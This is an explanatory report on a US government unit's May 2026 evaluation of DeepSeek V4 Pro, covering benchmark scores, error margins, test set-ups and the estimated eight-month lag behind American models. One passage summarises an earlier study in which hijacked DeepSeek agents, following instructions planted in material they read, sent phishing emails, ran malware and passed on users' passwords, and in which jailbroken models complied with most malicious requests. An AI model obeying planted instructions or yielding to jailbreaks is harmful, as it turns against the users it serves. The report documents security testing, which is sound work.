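# CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

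## Who tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and what they found

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview version on 24 April 2026 and let anyone download it. On 1 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government unit that tests AI models, published its own measurements. CAISI judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, placed it about eight months behind the best American models, and found it cheaper on most tests than an American model of similar ability. The eight-month figure combines many test results into one estimate, and its reliability depends on how CAISI calculated it.

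### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the government set up within NIST following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines for safe AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised a body friendlier to innovators. Testing remained central to its work. Lutnick's list of tasks included evaluating AI capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity,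 biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also included assessing both American and "adversary" systems, the task that covers the V4 Pro evaluation.

CAISI works with American companies through voluntary agreements. Four days after the V4 Pro report, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because it could download V4 Pro.

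The unit is small for what the government asks of it. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Its leadership has also changed repeatedly. In April 2026, the month of the V4 Pro tests, the government hired a director and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

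Since then the unit has changed its name a second time. President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects inside NASA. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page used the new name by 30 September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same tasks Lutnick set in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". The Associated Press reported in early November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. That is no longer quite true, because by early December NIST was listing new CAISSI documents. They include a draft guide to evaluating how much help from AI improves people's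 performance, which is open for comment until February 2027.

### The model

DeepSeek released two models on 24 April, V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash. Each is a very large set of numbers, known as parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Only 49 billion, about 3 per cent, are active at any one time, because the model uses a "mixture of experts" design. The network contains many specialised sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for each piece of text. All the parameters still have to be held in memory, but each step takes far less computation than the total suggests.

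Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. V4 Pro can take in up to one million tokens at once, enough for several novels or a large body of code, and DeepSeek (2026) made that length the default across its services. Long inputs normally take a lot of computation and memory, because the model has to keep track of everything that came before. Much of the engineering in V4 went into reducing both. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for storing earlier text. Companies also charge for their models by the token, and testers use tokens to limit how much work a model may put into a task.

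V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The American models in CAISI's comparison are closed, and customers can use them only through services the developers authorise. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's notes from the day of release, gives the download size as 865 gigabytes and the licence as MIT, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Willison thought V4 Pro was probably the largest open-weight model yet, ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

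Because V4 Pro's weights are open, CAISI was able to run the model on cloud servers of its own choosing and did not have to send its test questions, some of which are secret, to a service operated by DeepSeek. CAISI's May report covers only the April release, which DeepSeek called a preview. An updated version, V4 Pro 0813, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 13 August. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the update, describes it as superseding the preview.

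### How a test of this kind works

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the model's results on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. They cover five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Most of the nine are public, so their tasks or answers may be in the internet text that models learn from. If they are, a model can score well because it has seen them before, a problem researchers call contamination. The usual defence is a non-public benchmark, whose owner withholds the tasks, and CAISI used two of these.

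Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. Recent models can work through a problem in writing first, and a setting usually called reasoning effort controls how much of this they do. Higher effort uses more tokens and costs more, but it tends to improve results on hard problems. CAISI ran V4 Pro at "max", DeepSeek's highest setting. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at a setting also called "max", and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini at "xhigh". All four models therefore ran at high effort, but each developer defines its own settings, and they don't represent equal amounts of reasoning.

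Some tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, require a model to look through files, change something, run the program and see what happens. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers use software called an agent scaffold to carry out the commands the model writes and feed back the results for its next step. CAISI used a simple scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and which comes ready-made with the evaluation software Inspect. CAISI also capped each attempt in "weighted tokens", a measure that counts each token the model writes as one and each token it reads as a fraction of one. The cap was 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and one million on two other agent benchmarks, one in software engineering and one in cybersecurity.

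Holding the scaffold and budget constant keeps the comparison between models fair, but does not guarantee that any model performs at its best. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks this is probably because the instructions, scaffold and token budget differ. A model's score on an agent task therefore depends partly on the scaffold, and scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable even on the same benchmark.

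A wrong setting can also make a downloaded model perform worse without anyone noticing. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and, to check its installation, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This is good evidence against a major setup error, but weaker evidence for the agent tasks, where the model has to use tools correctly over many steps and a subtler fault could go undetected.

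### The three findings

CAISI's claim that V4 Pro is the most capable Chinese model covers only the Chinese models CAISI had evaluated by then. V4 Pro ranked first among them across the five domains taken together.

A country's frontier consists of the models that, on release, outscored every earlier model from that country. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a little over eight months earlier, in August 2025. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, so the two sets of tests differ by about half a year. CAISI based its estimate on results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, which it combined using a method borrowed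 from the scoring of school exams.

The eight-month lag measures how long before April 2026 American models reached V4 Pro's level. It does not predict how long DeepSeek would need to catch up with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in CAISI's table. It also excludes models that American companies had built but not released, because CAISI compared V4 Pro only with publicly released models. CAISI has access to some unreleased models through agreements with developers, so it may well know more about how V4 Pro compares with them than it has published.

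CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller, cheaper models, which scored slightly below V4 Pro overall. V4 Pro cost less on 5 of the 7 benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These figures are for the cost of solving a task, not the price per token. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run if it uses many of them. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token. The comparison therefore shows only that V4 Pro is usually cheaper than one roughly comparable model.

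CAISI's testing took a week at most, unless it had early access to the model, which it does not mention. DeepSeek released the weights on 24 April, and CAISI dates the evaluation to that month. NIST published the results on 1 May and updated the page on 2 May without noting what had changed.

### What CAISI did not test

The May report covers V4 Pro's capability and cost. It does not cover whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists manipulation, or whether it repeats Chinese government positions. The cybersecurity benchmark measures how well the model breaks into systems, not how well it withstands attack. The report also has no results on biological or chemical weapons, though Lutnick had named both among the risks for CAISI to examine.

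The omission is noticeable because CAISI had looked at several of these questions before. In September 2025 it published a broader study of three earlier DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, alongside four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security and censorship as well as performance and cost. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

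CAISI also tried jailbreaking, the use of specially worded prompts to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. These numbers don't apply to V4 Pro, which is a new model with different training. CAISI's May report has no measurements showing whether DeepSeek had closed these gaps by April 2026.

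## CAISI's test results in five domains

### The set-up

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its cloud servers using H200 and B200 chips, NVIDIA processors designed for large AI models. According to NIST, CAISI used DeepSeek's settings for how much text the model could take in and write, how random its word choices could be, what standing instructions it received and whether its earlier reasoning remained available to it during a task.

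The exact weights behind CAISI's token caps on the three agent benchmarks appear in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a newer Chinese open-weight model:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The formula has two input terms because an agent reads the same text many times. At every step the scaffold sends the model the whole history of the task, so a file that the model opened early on may appear in its input fifty times. The file then counts once toward unique input and fifty times toward total input. Suppose that in one attempt a model writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 tokens of new material and takes in 10 million tokens in total, including repeats. The attempt uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 346,000 weighted tokens. This is under the 500,000 cap on SWE-Bench Verified and about a third of the million allowed on PortBench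 and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

Generating text uses up the budget much faster than anything else, and a model's reasoning normally counts as generated text, so a model that reasons at length before each step gets fewer steps. V4 Pro ran at its highest reasoning setting, and CAISI did not report how many of its attempts ended because the budget ran out.

### The scores

The table shows CAISI's May results as percentages. The last column gives the standard errors that CAISI published for V4 Pro in July, in percentage points.

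| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (imputed) | not published |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 2.8 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 5.4 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 3.1 |
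| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 2.1 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 | not published |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 1.3 |

A standard error estimates how much a score would typically change if CAISI had used a different set of similar questions. The combined error for two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A difference between their scores of less than about twice the combined error could easily be chance. This rule is cautious here because all the models faced the same benchmarks, so a hard set of questions would lower all their scores together.

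### Cybersecurity

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult "capture-the-flag" challenges that CAISI took from a training platform at Arizona State University. In these exercises, as NIST explains, a competitor has to exploit a vulnerable system or examine software to find a secret string, the flag. A model either submits the right string or fails. These competitions usually last a day or two, after which the organisers' servers disappear. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani et al., 2025) describes the university's effort to preserve the challenges so that students can keep practising. The challenges are therefore public, and CAISI does not count this benchmark among its two non-public ones.

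V4 Pro's 32 per cent is level with GPT-5.4 mini, 14 points below Opus 4.6 and 39 below GPT-5.5. The gap with GPT-5.5 is the widest in the table, but V4 Pro's score is also the table's least certain number. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated the overall score with item response theory (IRT), the exam-scoring method it also used for the eight-month lag. IRT estimates each challenge's difficulty from other models' results, and V4 Pro's ability from its results on the challenges it attempted. CAISI can then calculate V4 Pro's chance of solving each remaining challenge, and so the share of the whole set it would probably have solved. The calculation assumes that challenges that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro.

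CAISI gave neither the size of the subset nor the reason for using one, and in July it still listed the score as 32 without an error estimate. If V4 Pro had attempted all 285 challenges, a score of 32 per cent would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. If it had attempted only 50, the error would be nearer 6.6 points, and the gap to GPT-5.5 would still be more than five times the combined error. A badly chosen subset could add to the error, but it would have to be very unrepresentative to explain the 39-point gap. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 mini, but the two models could well be several points apart in either direction.

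CAISI says in its July report that it ran GPT-5.5 with its system-level safeguards, the filters OpenAI places around the model, switched off to reduce refusals. The GPT-5.5 scores in that report match the May scores once rounded, so they probably come from the same runs. The public version of GPT-5.5 might therefore be less useful for these tasks than its 71 per cent score suggests, while anyone who downloads V4 Pro gets it without such filters. Switching the safeguards off is the right choice for comparing the models' underlying ability.

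### Software engineering

SWE-Bench Verified, which OpenAI developed, contains 489 real problems from 12 popular open-source projects, including Django, a tool for building websites, and matplotlib, which draws charts. The model receives a project's code and a written description of a fault or requested change, then has to find and edit the relevant files. CAISI runs test cases on the result. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent, a gap a little over twice the combined error. DeepSeek's own figure for this benchmark comes from a different set-up and is not directly comparable.

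V4 Pro's standard error on this test is oddly large. A score of 74 per cent on 489 tasks should have a standard error of about 2.0 points, which is what CAISI reports for GLM-5.2 at nearly the same score. V4 Pro's error of 2.8 points would fit a run of about 250 tasks. CAISI may have tested V4 Pro on only half the benchmark, although it mentions using a subset only for the cybersecurity test.

PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark, and its tasks are secret. Each task gives the model a working command-line tool (a program that people operate by typing instructions) and asks it to write a version in another programming language that behaves the same way. CAISI has published few other details, but *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark based on the same idea, shows how such a test can work. It covers 21 software projects and checks each program through the commands or requests that a user would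 send. The old and new programs can have completely different code as long as the same input produces the same output, so one set of tests can serve for every language. *RepoMod-Bench* also hides those tests from the agent, which could otherwise write code that passes them and does little else.

PortBench also uses hidden tests, and its score is the percentage of them that the new program passes. V4 Pro's average of 44 per cent could come from many half-working programs, or from a few good ones and many failures, so it doesn't show how many tools the model ported successfully.

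GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent, 34 points higher than V4 Pro. V4 Pro's largest published error, 5.4 points, is on this benchmark, but the gap is still more than five times the two models' combined error. Opus 4.6 was 16 points ahead of V4 Pro. CAISI has not published an error for Opus 4.6's score, but the newer Opus 4.8 scored almost the same, with an error of 4.0 points. If Opus 4.6's error is similar, its lead is also too large to put down to chance. Chance could easily explain the 3-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini.

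On the two software benchmarks, V4 Pro is close to the best American models at repairing existing projects but far behind them at rewriting a whole program. One possible reason is that repairs are shorter work and may touch only a few lines. Another is that the repair benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, is public, so models may have seen its answers in training. That possibility also bears on the value of secret tests in general.

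### Natural sciences

OpenAI's FrontierScience has an Olympiad track of short-answer problems and a Research track of open-ended problems that are each meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). CAISI's May page mentions both kinds of problem, but its July report shows that CAISI ran only the Olympiad track. The public version of that track has 100 questions, which OpenAI developed with 42 former olympiad medallists and national team coaches. One sample question concerns two heavy bodies in a rotating frame of reference and asks where a small third body could sit in equilibrium. The answer is a single formula. Because a correct formula can be written in many ways, a second language model judges whether the answer matches the reference.

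GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent, V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 74, and Opus 4.6 scored 72. The difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is 1.3 times the combined error, so the test provides little basis for ranking any of the four. Reasoning effort can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 rose from 67.5 to 77.1 per cent on the same track when they raised its reasoning effort.

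The test may also slightly favour OpenAI's competitors. Question writers tested drafts on OpenAI's internal models and changed or dropped the questions those models answered correctly, which Wang and colleagues expect to bias the results against those models relative to others. GPT-5.5 is a later model, but it may share some of its predecessors' weaknesses. The Research track would have left much more room for differences, as GPT-5.2 scored only 25 per cent on it. However, its grading is looser because a model awards points against a ten-point rubric.

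GPQA-Diamond is an older multiple-choice test of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts answered each question correctly, and most non-experts got it wrong. When researchers released the full GPQA set in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent against an expert baseline of 70, according to Wang and colleagues. On the Diamond questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent (179 correct answers) and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent (189). The gap is about twice the combined error. V4 Pro scored 1 point below Opus 4.6 and 3 points above GPT-5.4 mini.

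### Abstract reasoning

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In other puzzles, the solver places a series of objects, and the position of each depends on the one before.

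People can solve these puzzles without training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 members of the public, and its evaluation sets include only those that at least two people solved. Solvers took a few minutes per puzzle. The best AI models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as noise.

Less than a year later, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent in CAISI's test, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 mini has no score because its run had technical problems. CAISI used the 120 "semi-private" puzzles. The foundation doesn't publish these, but testers have sent them to commercial AI services, so some may have leaked. CAISI gave no standard error for this benchmark. If each puzzle is marked right or wrong, V4 Pro's standard error would be about 4.5 points, which is small compared with its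 33-point gap to GPT-5.5.

CAISI's percentages are not directly comparable with those on the foundation's leaderboard, because CAISI took a plain average over the puzzles and the foundation combines results differently. The method can affect the score because about a third of the candidate puzzles in the human trials had more than one grid to complete, and a solver could get only some of the grids right. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, 6 points above CAISI's figure. The averaging method may explain the difference, although separate runs of the same model would also vary somewhat.

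The software around a model, called a scaffold, can also change its score. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified a system that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. This raised its score from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to 31 dollars. CAISI held scaffolds and token budgets constant, so no model in its table should have had this kind of advantage over the others.

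Practice may still have given some models an advantage. Chollet and colleagues noticed that another Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, named the colours that ARC assigns to its numbers, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. They concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training and that such familiarity helps on new puzzles, though they couldn't measure how much. The score therefore reflects a mixture of general reasoning and experience with the format. Nobody outside the companies knows how much ARC practice V4 Pro or GPT-5.5 had.

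### Mathematics

The three mathematics benchmarks consist of advanced high-school contest problems that CAISI adapted from public competitions. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems, and SMT 2025, from the Stanford Math Tournament, has 58. Only the final answer counts toward a model's score.

V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on all three mathematics tests, beating Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini each time. The tests are short, so its scores differed from GPT-5.5's by very few problems. On OTIS-AIME, V4 Pro missed about one problem out of 30 and GPT-5.5 missed none. Both missed two out of 55 on PUMaC. On SMT, V4 Pro missed two or three out of 58 and GPT-5.5 missed about one.

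The published margins of error are smaller than a single run through so few problems would produce, which suggests that CAISI gave the models each problem several times. Repetition averages out random variation in a model's answers to a given problem, but it doesn't make 30 problems a broader sample of mathematics.

GPT-5.5's largest lead over V4 Pro in mathematics is 3 points, and the wording of the instructions can change scores by more than that. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it used a prompt from the developer that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores on the same three benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

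### Why some gaps are wide and others narrow

GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 33 to 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than 7 on the other six benchmarks. The gaps on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics contests may be narrow because those tests have become too easy, as the leading scores are close to 100. That does not explain the gaps of 5 and 7 points on FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 scored 79 and 81 per cent, about the same as on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

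GPT-5.4 mini scored within 4 points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks that both completed. It also trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on the cybersecurity test and 37 on PortBench, but by only 8 on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 on FrontierScience. OpenAI made both GPT models, so the uneven gaps are not peculiar to DeepSeek or to Chinese training methods. Some of these benchmarks spread models of different strength much further apart than others do. The missing ARC-AGI-2 score would have shown whether the same holds there.

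Long tasks may widen the gaps between models because mistakes accumulate. If a task takes 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 61 per cent of tasks, while one that does so 98 per cent of the time finishes about 36 per cent. This is only an illustration, since real agents can correct some of their errors, but porting a program and working through a hard security challenge are somewhat like this. So are ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence and fill in a grid of up to 900 cells. DeepSeek's earlier models showed a similar pattern. NIST reported in September 2025 that they trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity.

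Tests on which the best models score near the maximum can still distinguish strong models from weak ones. In CAISI (2025), an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, scores on OTIS-AIME ranged from 58 per cent for DeepSeek's R1 to 92 per cent for GPT-5. DeepSeek's models had improved at short, hard questions with definite answers. V3.1 scored 78 per cent on OTIS-AIME and 79 per cent on GPQA, while V4 Pro scored 97 and 90 per cent.

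These tests no longer rank the leading models well. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company has stopped running the test on new models for the same reason. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3 per cent, by the newer GPT-6 Astra, less than a percentage point above CAISI's result for GPT-5.5.

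CAISI's July table shows that a saturated test can hide large differences between models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and V4 Pro scored 90.4. They tied on OTIS-AIME and SMT, but Opus 4.8 was 13 points ahead on SWE-Bench Verified and 17 points ahead on PortBench.

The older results also complicate the comparison with GPT-5, which CAISI considers V4 Pro's nearest American equivalent. Four of the nine benchmarks in the May table also appear in CAISI's 2025 results, and V4 Pro scores higher than GPT-5 on all four: 74 against 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, 90 against 87 on GPQA, 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME and 96 against 92 on SMT. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations, which would matter most for SWE-Bench Verified. Unless such changes explain all four differences, V4 Pro's results on other benchmarks brought its overall estimate down to GPT-5's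 level.

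## DeepSeek's own scores compared with CAISI's

DeepSeek published its own test results when it released V4 Pro, and they make the model look about as strong as the American models released early in 2026. CAISI contrasted these results with its own findings. But DeepSeek's written claims about V4 Pro were more modest than its scores might suggest, so DeepSeek and CAISI disagree less than CAISI's summary implies.

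### The scores

*DeepSeek-V4* compares V4 Pro with three American and two Chinese models on 22 benchmarks. The table shows six of those benchmarks and omits the Chinese models. Scores are percentages except for Codeforces and GDPval-AA, which are ratings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 90.1 |
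| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 37.7 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | no score | 3168 | 3052 | 3206 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 80.8 | no score | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | 1619 | 1674 | 1314 | 1554 |

CAISI took DeepSeek's data to mean V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is a fair reading. Of the 21 benchmarks with scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, V4 Pro won 8 and lost 13, mostly by small margins. On the 20 of these scored from 0 to 100, V4 Pro averages 1 point more than Opus 4.6. It is almost exactly level with GPT-5.4 on the 15 such benchmarks they share. V4 Pro's results look slightly better because of two tests of factual recall, on which it did unusually well. Without them,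 it ties with Opus 4.6 and falls nearly 2 points behind GPT-5.4.

DeepSeek built the Codeforces test itself, using 114 problems from 14 top-division programming contests held between May and November 2025. V4 Pro wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek treated 10 of them, chosen at random, as a series of submissions. For each problem solved, the model got the median score of the human contestants who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. DeepSeek says the resulting rating would place V4 Pro 23rd among human competitors. For Terminal Bench, DeepSeek's main table gives V4 Pro's score of 67.9 on the original set of tasks rather than its higher score of about 72 on a corrected subset.

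Models in the same row were not always tested under the same conditions. DeepSeek says it re-ran Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two tests with very long documents to standardise the set-up, but it doesn't say it did this for the coding tests. Its SWE-Bench Verified scores for those two models match the developers' own figures, as listed in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, so that row probably shows each model in a set-up chosen by its developer.

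GPT-5.4 has no score on SWE-Bench Verified, probably because OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro scored 55.4 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, about 2 points below both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

### The claim

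*DeepSeek-V4* says in its introduction that V4 Pro outperforms GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concludes that V4 Pro trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek doesn't explain how it arrived at this range, but the range is, if anything, cautious. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, more than four months before V4 Pro, and GPT-5.4 came out about two months before it, so a model that falls between them would be roughly two to five months behind.

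DeepSeek also rated V4 Pro slightly below the leading closed models on public benchmarks for agent tasks. For an internal test, it collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 after checking their quality. V4 Pro completed 67 per cent, against 47 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 70 for Opus 4.5, or 73 with its reasoning switched on. DeepSeek says V4 Pro "approaches" Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released exactly five months earlier. The difference between 67 and 70 per cent is one task out of 30, so this test can't separate the two models. The comparison still suggests that DeepSeek saw V4 Pro's programming as roughly five months behind.

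Other internal results are mixed. In a blind comparison on 30 Chinese office tasks, human judges rated V4 Pro's work at least as good as Opus 4.6's 63 per cent of the time. On the hardest Chinese writing prompts, judges preferred the older Opus 4.5 by 52 per cent to 46. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Just over half said yes and 39 per cent leaned towards yes. Respondents complained of trivial mistakes and occasional overthinking.

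NIST doesn't mention DeepSeek's statement that it was 3 to 6 months behind. CAISI inferred the two-month lag in NIST's report from DeepSeek's scores, but press coverage attributed the comparison to DeepSeek. For example, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that DeepSeek pitched the model as roughly on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's stated lag is two to five months shorter than CAISI's eight-month estimate, while the lag CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's scores is six months shorter.

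DeepSeek's estimate covers only reasoning benchmarks, while CAISI's also includes cybersecurity and software engineering. V4 Pro could be four months behind in reasoning and much further behind in cybersecurity, in which case both estimates would be reasonable.

### The two benchmarks both sides ran

Only GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified appear in both sets of results, so they are the only direct check on DeepSeek's numbers. The GPQA scores are close, with DeepSeek reporting 90.1 per cent and CAISI 90.4. CAISI used this benchmark to check its installation, so a large disagreement would presumably have led it to look for a fault before publishing.

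Agreement on GPQA is also to be expected, because the test has few settings to vary and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, found that developers' scores on it match those from independent runs. When Epoch tried different prompts and randomness settings on one open-weight model, the scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

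On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reports a score of 80.6 per cent and CAISI reports 73.6. The 7-point gap is about twice the combined standard error of the two scores, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. CAISI used 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but this explains little of the gap. If DeepSeek ran all 500 and V4 Pro solved all 11 that CAISI left out, removing them would lower DeepSeek's score only to 80.2.

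The limits on each attempt differ much more. DeepSeek used its own framework, which gave V4 Pro one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model could take up to 500 steps and have up to 512,000 tokens of text in its context at any one time. CAISI used the simple ReAct agent with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for the whole attempt.

Suppose that at each step a model writes 1,000 tokens and reads 2,000 new ones. By step 107 it has written 107,000 tokens, read 214,000 new ones and, counting rereading, taken in about 17 million. Under CAISI's formula this adds up to almost 500,000 weighted tokens, and the attempt ends. Under DeepSeek's limits the model could continue until about step 170, when its history would fill the 512,000 tokens. Most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI, so many attempts would finish long before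 either point. CAISI's tighter budget would mainly cause a model to fail some of the harder tasks.

### Does the set-up explain the gap?

If CAISI's set-up lowered every model's score equally, Opus 4.6 should have lost about 7 points as well. It lost only about 2, falling from the 80.8 per cent Anthropic reported to 79 per cent in CAISI's test. That could mean DeepSeek's figure is inflated, perhaps because DeepSeek had tuned its framework and its model to each other.

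However, the comparison with Opus 4.6 is weak evidence. V4 Pro lost about 5 points more than Opus 4.6 did, which is only 1.2 times the combined standard error of the four scores. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because the scores come from largely the same tasks, but the difference could still easily be due to chance. Set-ups also affect some models much more than others. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on this benchmark by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

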